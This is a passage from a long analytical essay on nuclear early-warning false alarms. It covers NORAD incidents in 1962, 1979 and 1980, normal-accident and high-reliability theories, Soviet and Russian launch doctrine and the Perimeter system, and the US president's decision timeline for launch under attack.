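Safeguards can also fail together if one cause weakens them all. Suppose four safeguards each fail to stop one false warning in ten. If their failures are independent, all four will fail for one false warning in 10,000. Now suppose that one warning in a hundred comes during a crisis, when fear of attack makes each safeguard fail half the time. All four then fail for one in 16 of those warnings, which raises the overall rate to about 7 in 10,000. More than four-fifths of these failures would occur during crises. The NORAD alarms did not coincide with an acute confrontation with Moscow, so they provide little evidence of how the safeguards would perform in one.

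Brown also said that the people involved had acted responsibly and with good judgement at every level. Bruce Blair, quoted by the Arms Control Association, gave a harsher account. He reported that in the two scariest false warnings, crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm when the rules for launch on warning allowed three, and that they were fired on the spot. Eight minutes matches the Air Force's chronology for November 1979, but the claim about the firings relies on Blair's word. Even if he was right, the crews correctly judged the warnings false. Their superiors would have been objecting that they took too long for a president who might want to launch on warning.

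### Whether early steps can be undone

SAC's order to start the bombers' engines drew much of the public concern in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater called it prudent and "not an untoward move". They distinguished between protecting a force and using it. Crews can shut their engines down again, and a command aircraft that has taken off can land. Sending bombers on an attack would have taken "many more steps", all under the control of senior civilian and military leaders. Protective steps may also make a mistaken launch less likely, because a president whose bombers can escape has less reason to fire missiles on an uncertain warning.

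The events of 3 June support this, since the crews shut down their engines about two minutes after the order to start them. Podvig, who criticizes much else in the Senate report, agrees in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that starting the engines was "arguably a reversible step" with no potential to escalate on its own. He objects to SAC starting them again on 6 June, and to its waiting 13 minutes after the conference ended before cancelling the alert.

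The senators' published report covers only whether such a step could lead to an American attack. It does not discuss how the step might look from Moscow, a question Shulman had raised inside the State Department after the November alarm. Starting engines for two minutes would probably cause little concern in peacetime, but during a crisis Soviet officers could have mistaken this precaution for preparations to strike and taken precautions of their own.

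### Whether each failure led to a repair

According to the senators' list of completed and planned work, the Air Force checked more than 400 circuits and 3,000 wires in the 427M system after June 1980 and corrected the wiring errors it found. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a number from a message's contents and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way. This check could have exposed the stray 2s if the computer had calculated the number before the message reached the faulty multiplexer. Other work, such as bypassing a 20-year-old communications device, was to continue until 1983.

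These repairs took place, but they may not have made false alarms rarer overall. Brown's rule about test computers did not keep test data out of the live system in March 1980, and the fault in June had a different cause. Repairs make the whole system safer only if they remove faults faster than new equipment and software introduce them, and neither Brown nor the senators tried to show that they did. The senators themselves wrote that false alerts "will occur".

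### The interest in reassurance

Brown's memorandum to Carter ended with points to use if Congress, the press or allies asked questions. One was that the incident was "completely contained within the command and control community", which was somewhat overstated, since air defence fighters had taken off. Odom thought the memorandum added little, but that the president should read it "if only for the record".

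Brown's account may still be true, but some reassuring claims rest on little more than an official's word. One is his statement that no nuclear forces went on alert in November 1979, which the Union of Concerned Scientists contradicts. The senators relied on briefings at NORAD and on their staff's talks with Pentagon and Air Force officials. Their finding that all the command posts disbelieved the June data within minutes came from interviews with Air Force personnel, who had a strong interest in remembering it that way.

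### The senators' own doubts

Hart and Goldwater had more doubts than their verdict suggests. They noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had decided that the data were false. They worried about a missed attack as well as a false alarm, and wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system. They also asked, without answering, whether any checklist could cover every situation and whether training gave officers the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgement.

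Podvig thinks officers deferred too easily to the checklists, since those who distrusted the display still went through the conferences. He also sees a drawback in the senators' fear of planted data, because officers trained to suspect a trick may hesitate to dismiss an obvious fault.

The senators found the management of the warning system "disturbing", though they saw no evidence that it had contributed to the June alarms. After a reorganisation, four Air Force commands shared the work. SAC had the sensors, a second command had the communications and electronics, a third ran the post in Cheyenne Mountain and interpreted the data, and a fourth developed new equipment. The senators traced this to ten years of cuts in air defence, made partly under pressure from Congress to shrink headquarters staffs. Missile warning had lost priority along with air defence, although the need for it had grown.

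The senators recommended that the defense secretary study how to put the money, equipment and staff under one commander, and report to the Senate by March 1981. SAC was one of the two obvious candidates for that command. But the senators wanted to keep the job of deciding whether an attack was under way separate from that of responding to it, because both would fall at a time of "incredible tension" and call for different judgements. Everyone they asked agreed, but they found that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

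## The view that luck and weak organisations mattered more

Hart and Goldwater saw no evidence that poor management of the warning system had contributed to the alarms of June 1980, but Scott Sagan thought management and design were the main problem. In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, he argued that organisations such as NORAD and SAC will keep producing dangerous errors however hard they try to prevent them. Sagan had worked for the director of the Pentagon's Joint Staff in the mid-1980s and obtained many of the records he used under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *Book* (1993), a Roanoke Times report on his findings.

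Kelly's *Operation Falling Leaves* (2012) quotes long passages from Sagan's book. Sagan asked how imperfect people running imperfect machines had avoided an accidental nuclear explosion, and whether the military had done something "extremely intelligent" or had "merely been extremely lucky". To find out, he compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology.

### Two theories of accidents

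The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory of normal accidents in a 1984 book, after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In these accidents, several small failures, none serious alone, combine in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow argued that two features of a system make them likely. One is interactive complexity, meaning the parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. The other is tight coupling, meaning each step follows quickly from the one before, with little chance to stop the process or try something else.

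A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to correct mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts interact. Perrow expected a serious accident sooner or later in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant, however careful the operators were. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

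Complexity and tight coupling also require opposite kinds of management, because complexity requires giving people on the spot the freedom to work out what is happening, while tight coupling requires fixed rules and instant obedience. Hart and Goldwater had encountered this problem when they asked whether duty officers had the right balance between checklists and judgement.

Perrow worried less about early warning than his theory might suggest, and Sagan applied the theory more pessimistically than Perrow had. Perrow thought there were so many checks between a false warning and a launch that well-meaning people could hardly cause a launch by accident.

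Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley developed the rival view, high-reliability theory, in the 1980s. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people perform dangerous operations thousands of times with very few accidents. They credited this record to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, authority for people at the scene, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

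A long run without disaster fits both theories, so Sagan looked for smaller things on which their predictions differ. If high-reliability theory is right, the records of a warning system should show few serious errors and an organisation that learned quickly from each. Perrow's theory predicts odd combinations of errors, backups that make problems worse, and reports that understate the errors.

### The Moorestown report of 28 October 1962

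When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, it had no radar to detect their launch, because the BMEWS radars faced north. The Air Force hurriedly turned radars at Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama towards Cuba, and called the network Falling Leaves. The operators expected at most five minutes between detecting a missile and its impact in the southern United States.

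Moorestown started work on 24 October. Two days later a missile appeared on its screens. It was an American Titan II on a test flight from Florida, and nobody had told the operators to expect it. In the passages that Kelly quotes, they took "a few tense minutes" to see that it was heading south-east and would not land in the United States. The Pentagon had postponed a launch that would have crossed Cuba on 24 October because of how it might look from the island, but apparently no one had considered how such tests might look on the new American radars.

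The false alarm that best fits Perrow's theory came just before 9 a.m. on 28 October. Moorestown's staff were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. The confused operators telephoned NORAD to say that a missile would hit 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The fullest account is in a list of nuclear mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group. The list follows Sagan's book where sources differ.

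NORAD alerted its whole command. The predicted impact time of 9:02 passed without an explosion, and staff at Moorestown explained the mistake. *Attack on Tampa*, a short account from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, gives the same time and target and adds that the operators found the cause quickly.

The alarm came from a test tape and a satellite together, and both were routine. Crews test their equipment with simulated data, and satellites cross radar beams every day. But the crisis had removed both of the usual ways to resolve the confusion. The facility that normally notified Moorestown of passing satellites had other work, and the backup radars were not running. Laredo did not start until later that day, and an official Air Defense Command history on The Black Vault, a website for declassified documents, dates Thomasville's start to the early hours of 30 October.

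The absence of an explosion at the predicted impact time showed that the report was false, but such evidence comes too late for anyone who intends to act before the warhead lands. The report also described a single missile, which would have been an unusual way to begin a war, and there is no sign that anyone moved towards retaliation. Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles at about nine that same morning, Washington time. Officers might have found the report easier to believe a day earlier, when Soviet forces in Cuba had just shot down an American reconnaissance plane.

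At 5:26 that afternoon there was another alarm. The Laredo station had only just started work, and its operators mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD's staff thought the call came from Moorestown, which they trusted more, and Moorestown's staff did not correct them. By the time NORAD's commander heard about the warning, there had been no impact, and the warning had little credibility.

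Sagan found these alarms in the stations' logbooks and unit histories and through interviews. The official after-action reports mentioned no serious false warnings, and one recommended setting up the same network in any future crisis. This is good evidence for his claim that organisations leave failures out of their own records. Omissions from other official records are weaker evidence. The Air Defense Command history mentions no false warning from Falling Leaves, but it covers only the Thomasville station, which was not yet working on 28 October. Six of the 88 pages in NORAD's summary for the second half of 1962 cover the crisis, according to the American Historical Association, but NORAD's historians had just finished a separate study of it.

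### Safeguards that cause alarms

The Laredo radar was meant to confirm or contradict Moorestown, but it produced a false alarm on its first day. A backup station reduces false alarms if officers wait for two stations to agree, but increases them if any one station can raise the alarm. For example, if three radars each give a false report on one day in 30, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will give a false report on about one day in ten.

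Backups can also make a failure look like an attack. On the night of 24 November 1961, every line between SAC and NORAD went dead at the same time, which also cut SAC off from the BMEWS stations. The lines were supposed to be independent, so a simple breakdown seemed unlikely. SAC alerted its bases, and B-52 crews started their engines. But all the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

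A B-52 flying near the Thule radar in Greenland helped to end that scare by contacting the station by radio and reporting that there had been no attack. In January 1968 another B-52 caught fire in the same area and crashed on the ice seven miles from the base, setting off the conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation writes that nobody could then guarantee that such an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. If it had, a sensor at Thule would have reported a nuclear flash and the radio links through the station and the bomber would have gone silent, exactly as in a real attack. The B-52 patrols therefore helped to end one false alarm and could have caused a much more convincing one, but two cases are too few to tell whether they made the system safer overall.

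Alarm wiring can also be a hazard. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he had mistaken for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm, which sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off instead. The pilots believed that war had begun. Their planes were already moving down the runway when someone drove out from the command centre and signalled them to stop.

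The June 1980 alarms are probably the clearest case of a safeguard causing false warnings, because they came from NORAD's own line test. The engineers redesigned the test rather than removing it, because without it a broken line might have gone unnoticed, increasing the risk of a missed attack. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to ask how safeguards might fail before adding them, but it does not show that safeguards do not work.

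### Blaming the chip or the operator

According to the National Security Archive, Sagan saw the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as symptoms of "more serious problems" in the design of the command system. Officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or someone who had loaded the wrong tape. An organisation can replace a chip or discipline an operator without questioning the people who designed, funded and approved the system. Sagan thought that blaming chips and operators made officials slow to learn and let them persuade themselves that the system was foolproof.

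Official accounts could also be falsely reassuring. In the telegram it used to brief NATO allies in November 1979, the State Department said that the American fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. Sagan pointed out that there had been no such alert.

The evidence for this part of Sagan's argument is strong on what officials said in public, but weaker on what they said and did in private. As Podvig notes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Sagan wrote before many of the documents now available were released. In some of them, Brown warns Carter that an unrelated fault might one day cause another alarm, so he evidently did not think the system was foolproof. The Pentagon also publicly blamed "faulty message design" as well as the chip, and GAO's published report focused on design and management.

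In a 1979 memo, Marshall Shulman warned of a milder fault, "complacency" about false alerts. Someone drew lines through the text, and it is unclear whether the memo reached Secretary of State Vance. The memo gives one adviser's impression, but General Hartinger's letter to the Air Force Chief of Staff on 14 March 1980 lends it some support. Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November alarm, although he did not know what had caused it, and test data had entered the live system twice in the previous ten days.

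### The same fault in a crisis

Sagan also argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended differently. If a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time, or if relations with Moscow had been at breaking point, officers might have been "jumpier" and sent the bombers into the air, or worse. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Wright adds that communications between the command posts and the radars could have broken down. He thinks that low tension made officers more sceptical of the alarm in November 1979, which came seven weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

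Such a coincidence was plausible. The Soviet launches near the Kuril Islands that Odom recorded in March 1980 came little more than a week after those two leaks of test data.

It is less clear how much such a coincidence would have mattered. Satellites that detected four real launches in the Pacific would still have contradicted the mass attack shown on the screens in November 1979. But officers would have lost their simplest reason to disbelieve the warning, that the sensors had detected nothing, and would have needed more time to compare the details. The danger would have been greatest if a false display had shown only a few missiles.

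False alarms may become more common during a crisis, when people are most likely to believe them. In the 1962 crisis, the Air Force rushed unfinished radars into use, diverted the people who gave notice of satellites and relied on poorly trained crews at Laredo. The worked example of independent safeguards in the previous section probably understated the problem, because it assumed that a crisis would affect only how well people judged a warning.

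### Alerts that set each other off

A false alarm might also lead to war even if the warning alone convinces no one. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a sequence in which one side receives a false warning and raises the readiness of its forces while it checks. The other side detects this and raises its own. The first side then takes that response as confirmation of the original warning.

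In June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers reading data on an American alert could start a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Brown's memoranda to Carter did not address the question.

No public record shows the Soviet Union raising its own alert in response to an American false alarm. The Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had even detected the November 1979 alarm before the newspapers reported it. For the alerts to escalate, each side would also have to detect the other's precautions, report them and act before the first side cancelled its alert.

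The fear is more realistic when forces have already been on alert for days, as they had in October 1962. Sagan describes how crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fitted nuclear warheads to the ICBMs around a single missile due for a test, then launched the test missile on schedule. Arms Control Wonk (2010), quoting the passage, puts the number of added warheads at nine. Soviet observers might have learned of the warheads without knowing that the launch was only a test. In Europe, several NATO commanders raised their forces' readiness, although the alliance's supreme commander had agreed with the British prime minister not to. The head of Britain's bomber force brought it to 15 minutes' readiness without asking ministers. Soviet leaders could easily have read these separate decisions as one plan, though there is no evidence that they did.

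### What the histories leave out

Benoît Pelopidas, who organised the workshop on the Norwegian rocket, argues that official histories and much scholarship leave out the role of luck. Weiner (2023) contrasts his reading with the usual one, in which deterrence fails "safe" because people stay calm and safeguards work. On the usual account, near misses are rare exceptions that governments must tolerate for the sake of security. Pelopidas thinks some of them ended well because of luck rather than wise choices or good design.

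Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that it is dangerous for people to believe they controlled past nuclear crises, because they will be too confident about future ones. He examines three ways people have failed to learn from nuclear crises, and uses French archives to trace how France's understanding of the Cuban missile crisis changed. He also disputes the assumption that fear of nuclear weapons automatically makes leaders cautious, and wants security scholars to study luck as a subject in its own right.

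Luck here means that a good outcome depended on something the safeguards did not control. Petrov's presence in 1983 is a possible example, because another officer might have confirmed the false alarm as an attack. Chatham House reports that he was covering for a sick colleague that night. Bruce Blair, who had met him, thought Petrov had not been trained to tick boxes and accept a computer's assessment as final.

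Luck certainly affected who answered the telephone that night, but it saved the world only if the colleague would have judged the alarm differently and the officers and leaders above him would have acted on it. Nobody knows how the colleague would have judged it, and Podvig doubts that the officers and leaders would have acted.

### Repairs and learning

Some of Sagan's own evidence can support the high-reliability view. After the Titan II surprised staff at Moorestown on 26 October 1962, an Air Force colonel flew to Florida to explain the problem, and by the next day the test centre had changed its rules so that radar operators would be notified of launches. American test missiles apparently caused no more alarms during the crisis. Sagan called this rapid learning, and noted that the Moorestown staff had recognised the missile as harmless without any backup.

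According to Wright, the repair made after the moon alarm of 1960 also lasted. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not lead to alert measures. If he was right, either the errors had become less serious or officers had become better at dismissing them.

Perrow's theory is consistent with all this. Organisations often repair the fault they have just seen, and the next accident comes from a combination of events they had not thought of. The arrangement made on 27 October to give notice of missile launches did not address the combination of a satellite and a test tape on the 28th. But the theory doesn't predict how often new combinations will appear, or whether they will become rarer as engineers gain experience. Repairs could make a system much safer even if accidents always remained possible.

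### What would count against each side

The claim that an alarm "could have been worse" is hard to test because any past event would have ended differently if enough circumstances had changed. The claim is more useful when it specifies which circumstances would have to change and how many. The Moorestown report did reach NORAD, but it would have taken several more errors to cause a launch. Sagan accepted that none of the incidents he found had brought the country to the brink of nuclear disaster, according to the Roanoke Times.

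Optimists have a matching problem if they count only a war as a failure of the safeguards.

Bennett, who writes on how case studies can help assess nuclear risk, suggests comparing incidents in which leaders barely considered using nuclear weapons with those in which they came much closer. He warns that secrecy leaves the list of close calls incomplete and biased, though researchers can improve it. The bias could understate or overstate the danger, because governments may hide the most alarming cases, while researchers looking for close calls have little reason to publish uneventful logbooks.

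Those logbooks would provide one of the fairest tests. Sagan's case would be much weaker if the complete NORAD and Soviet logs from several crises contained few false warnings, and officers had used sensor data to dismiss each one well before the predicted impact. It would also be weaker if internal inquiries had usually traced alarms to faulty design and the repairs had made new kinds of alarm steadily rarer. The logs would seriously weaken the optimists' case if they showed backups repeatedly failing together, or a false warning reaching a leader who began preparing to launch. Evidence that one side's protective alert had set off the other's would also weaken the optimists' case, even if both sides had stood down within the hour.

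## Whether a government would launch on a warning alone

A false alarm can start a nuclear war only if someone acts on it before learning that it is false. People who trust the safeguards doubt that any leader would do this, while people who stress the role of luck think a frightened leader with a few minutes to decide might. The answer depends largely on what each country planned to do when its sensors indicated an attack, and Soviet plans differed from American ones.

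### The Soviet plan to wait

In the late 1960s, the Soviet government appointed a commission to settle a dispute between rival design bureaus over which missiles to build. According to Podvig, the commission considered launch on warning and rejected it. It recommended a "deep second strike", in which Soviet forces would absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever had survived.

American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so this plan was realistic. Launch on warning was much less realistic. The Soviet Union had no distant radars like the American one in Greenland, and its radars detected incoming missiles too late for leaders to make a considered decision. Satellites could give leaders some extra time, but only if they were willing to act on satellite data alone.

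Retaliation did not require many surviving missiles. In one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, but these were still expected to be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who accepted such figures had little reason to fire early for fear of losing their missiles.

In peacetime, Soviet equipment could not physically carry out a launch order. At least three levels of command stood above the satellite control centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. If an alarm passed their checks, the General Staff's duty officer would set up a call between the national leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would issue a preliminary command, which connected the links so that a launch order could go through. They would then wait for proof of an attack,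 normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before deciding whether to fire. Podvig thinks they might have chosen not to respond to a single missile, or even a single explosion.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began hardening its ICBMs so they could launch while warheads were hitting nearby silos. Western writers often translate the Russian name for this option, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, as "launch on warning". Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes since the 1960s, told Podvig that the Russian term meant firing after the first warheads had exploded but before the rest arrived. The American term "launch under attack" also covers launches before any warhead has exploded.

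*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, instead describes the main Soviet option as a "launch-on-warning strike", which the leader could order once the warning system had confirmed an attack. Explosions were a condition for launch only if a command post had lost contact with the leader. Podvig now considers the book's terminology mistaken, largely because of what Khromov told him.

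If the later account is right, Petrov's 1983 alarm could at worst have led to a preliminary command. Chatham House attributes far more to luck than Podvig does, but it describes the possible consequence in the same way.

Cases in which false signals did travel up the chain also support Podvig's argument. The training data that showed a Chinese attack in January 1978 reached the General Staff, and in March 1979 the system treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as real. Neither event started the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. One centre put its missiles on alert, but the others recognised the order as a mistake, which shows that Soviet officers were willing to question a machine.

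### Blair's objection

Forces News' *Man Who 'Saved The World' Dies At 77* (2017) quotes Bruce Blair as saying that the top Soviet leadership, told of an attack and "given only a couple of minutes to decide", would have decided to retaliate. He believed that by 1983 the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to answer one very quickly. According to the National Security Archive, he also argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning system improved.

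The two men disagree partly about whether waiting for explosions was a fixed requirement or only the intended practice. Podvig has described it as a necessary condition for a launch, but he concedes that the system technically allowed leaders to order one on warning data alone. Such an order would have been extremely risky, and the General Secretary almost certainly could not have given it alone. But because it was possible, the Soviet plan to wait does not by itself prove that nobody would have launched on a warning.

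Blair's scenario also omits what happens before someone tells the leaders that an attack is under way. In September 1983, officers at three higher command posts would have had to endorse a report of five missiles, based only on satellite data, before it reached Andropov. By then, the radars would have been close to showing whether the missiles were real.

Little public evidence exists on Soviet plans, and Podvig relies heavily on interviews and memoirs, some of which contradict him. Maloney (2015), in *Dangerously Straining the System*, cites a 2005 interview with General Matvei Burlakov, who had commanded Soviet forces in Germany. Burlakov said the plan was to strike pre-emptively when tensions first rose in a crisis, whatever Soviet diplomats said in public. In that post, he would have learned more about war plans for Europe than about those for ICBMs. But if he was right, leaders in a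 crisis might have taken a false alarm as the signal to carry out an existing plan.

Podvig's account of the procedure is more detailed and probably more accurate than Blair's. Under the procedure he describes, a launch in response to the 1983 alarm was very unlikely. Blair's argument is stronger for a crisis in which leaders already expect an attack, because a written procedure can't guarantee that frightened people will wait.

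The preliminary command was also a serious step, because it removed the physical barrier to a launch and could authorise a reserve command post to fire if the leaders were killed. But Podvig writes that the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high", because it was not a launch order.

### Perimeter

A country that plans to retaliate only after absorbing an attack risks losing everyone who can order the retaliation. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike on Moscow, and Perimeter was part of their answer. It consists of a command post and special rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once launched, the rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the unlocking codes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews, even if every other communication link has failed.

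A reserve command post could order a launch on its own only if three conditions held:

- The leaders had given permission in advance, probably together with the preliminary command.
- The post had lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff.
- Sensors had recorded nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

The designers originally considered having the system launch the rockets automatically if the leaders switched it on and then sent no order to stop within a set time. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, they gave this up partly because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the process. Podvig found a related idea in Soviet documents of the 1980s, to use the automatic mode in a period of threat and tell the adversary that it was on. The leadership did not support the idea enough, and he concludes that the system never operated in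 this mode. The popular picture of a machine that would launch a nuclear strike by itself is therefore probably wrong.

Perimeter can reduce the danger from false alarms. A leader who believes that retaliation will follow even after a successful strike on Moscow does not have to decide whether to launch in the first ten minutes. The leader can give the preliminary command and wait. If the alarm is false, no explosions follow and the missiles stay in their silos.

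But a false alarm could itself lead leaders to give the advance permission, which would leave only two conditions to be met. One of them, loss of contact with the leadership, can happen by accident, as when SAC lost its lines to NORAD in 1961. A nuclear accident or a very small attack by a third country might meet the other. All of this is unlikely to happen within an hour, and people at the reserve post would still have to decide, but they would be a few officers in a bunker with very little information. According to the National Security Archive, Blair was uneasy that Perimeter gave launch orders to so few people and automated so much.

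Perimeter could have discouraged an American strike on Moscow only if Americans knew it existed, but the Soviet Union kept the system secret and did not explain to Washington how its procedures favoured waiting.

According to *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020), US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan let certain senior officers order a nuclear launch if an enemy had struck and the top leaders were dead or out of reach. Delegating this authority took some pressure off the president to fire early, but it also gave many officers the power to start a nuclear war. The Clinton administration quietly withdrew the arrangement in about 1993.

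### The American option to launch under attack

American officials argued about launch on warning for twenty years before adopting it. National Security Council analysts under Eisenhower doubted that a warning should ever be enough to launch missiles that could not be recalled. In 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

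This resistance weakened because Soviet missiles became numerous and accurate enough to threaten the American ICBMs in their silos, and because the satellites of the early 1970s could detect launches within about a minute. In 1970 Harold Brown thought that the possibility of a launch on warning would make attacking the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. As defense secretary he supported adding a launch-under-attack option to the war plan. The first version used only ICBMs, but SAC persuaded him to include bombers and submarines.

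Odom wanted Carter to cancel the option to launch on warning. In a memorandum from the autumn of 1979, published by the National Security Archive, he argued that the sensors could not establish that an attack was aimed at the ICBMs. He also argued that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos", since the Soviet missiles would already have left, and that the explosions of the first American warheads could destroy those arriving in a later wave. Besides worrying about false alarms, he thought the option made little military sense even when the warning was true.

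His advice had no effect. Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning, National Security Decision Directive 13, kept launch on warning as an option while stating that the United States should not "rely on" it irrevocably. Soviet planners were to face "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". Later administrations have made a similar distinction. Huessy cites a 1999 press conference at which the White House official Bob Bell said the country had no launch-on-warning strategy and never had. That is true only in the sense that the United States did not depend on launching on warning. The option was in the plans, and missile crews practised it. Blair, who served in a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, rehearsed it so often that he knew the steps by heart.

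General Lee Butler, a former head of US strategic forces, gave the strongest testimony that practice differed from policy. He said that official policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that the military never accepted this in its operational plans. Instead, it built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Because Butler had led these forces, his testimony is better evidence of how officers expected a president to choose than carefully worded public documents are.

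### The president's few minutes

In the United States, the president is "the sole authority for employing U.S. nuclear weapons", according to the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, quoted by The Republic of Agora (2025). Blair explained in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the president has this authority because it keeps the weapons out of military hands and lets the country respond before incoming missiles arrive. The former CIA director Michael Hayden, quoted in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, said the system "is not designed to debate the decision".

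Blair reconstructed the sequence for a Russian attack with ICBMs alone:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | US satellites detect the rocket motors |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers contact the president and available advisers |
| 9–10 | A Pentagon duty officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
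| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president decides |
| 17–20 | The president proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Blair usually estimated that the president would have about six minutes to decide whether to launch, though in The Japan Times (2017) he put it at 10 at most. Radar confirmation arrives while the president is deliberating, so a president who waits until two kinds of sensor have detected an attack could have as little as two minutes left to decide.

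The president's advisers may be of limited help. The defense secretary and others join the call only if someone reaches them in time, they speak only if the president asks for their views, and they cannot veto a launch order.

On this timetable, a president might already have been on the line within the six minutes that officers took to dismiss the alarm of November 1979. In practice the call would probably not have gone out, because the officers doubted that warning almost from the start. A more convincing false alarm might reach the president before anyone had found the error.

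Presidents may already have received calls about a possible attack. Huessy knows of no conference at which anyone asked a president to consider using nuclear weapons. Blair writes that officers notified George W. Bush and Barack Obama of ambiguous threats several times as they happened, because newer missiles can change direction and their targets are hard to predict. Both statements can be true, because officers can notify a president of a threat without asking for a decision.

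Nobody knows what a president would decide. According to Blair, Reagan was appalled by the time limit and Obama thought it was crazy to make anyone decide so quickly. This is mildly reassuring, since presidents who distrust the procedure may refuse to follow it. A retired general told Blair that Carter, in an exercise, angrily ordered a massive strike in response to a limited Soviet one. The story is second-hand, and an exercise is a poor guide to behaviour in a real attack, but it suggests that a hurried president could also overreact to a true warning.

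The conclusion that nobody would launch on a warning alone is better supported for the Soviet Union than for the United States. American officers have dismissed every known false alarm, but American plans include a prepared option for the president to launch before any explosion, which Soviet plans, as Podvig describes them, lacked.

### Policies in 2026

In its last formal review of nuclear policy, in 2022, the US government stated that it keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on it, because its forces could withstand a first strike. In 2013, Obama had already directed the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning while keeping the option.

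The Trump administration has chosen a less formal "nuclear strategy review". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, and the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, plan to give more weight to limited nuclear strikes in regional wars. They may give less weight to "damage limitation", which means destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can do harm.

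This could make leaders either less or more likely to act on a false alarm. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that American plans to destroy Russian and Chinese missiles on the ground encourage those countries to fire early in a crisis. If so, dropping the requirement would make it easier for them to wait. Colby also regards regional nuclear war as a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), and a president who agreed would have good reason to doubt a sudden warning of hundreds of missiles. But more options for small strikes would make a false report of a few missiles easier to believe. Petrov's best argument in 1983 was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and an officer in Moscow or Beijing could not be so sure of that if Washington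 openly planned for limited nuclear war.

Russia's doctrine now mentions launch on warning directly. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use after receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies. The November 2024 version kept this condition and added another, a massive launch of other air and space weapons, such as aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, once they cross the Russian border. The Strategist, published by an Australian research institute, said such language confirmed that Russia's declared doctrine is launch on warning. Podvig agrees that the wording permits a launch based on sensor data alone, but thinks its purpose may be to make an attacker uncertain, which was also the aim of Reagan's directive. The doctrine lists conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons but doesn't commit it to using them. Podvig expects the underlying procedures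 to have changed little, because geography still gives Russian leaders very little time.

Russia's warning equipment has improved since 1995, though not steadily. The last Oko satellites stopped working around 2014, and for about a year Russia had no early-warning satellites. Between 2015 and 2022 it launched six satellites of a new system, EKS or Kupol, but it does not publish how many still work. New Voronezh radars have replaced most of the Soviet ones and closed old gaps around the border. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged the Voronezh station at Armavir in southern Russia.

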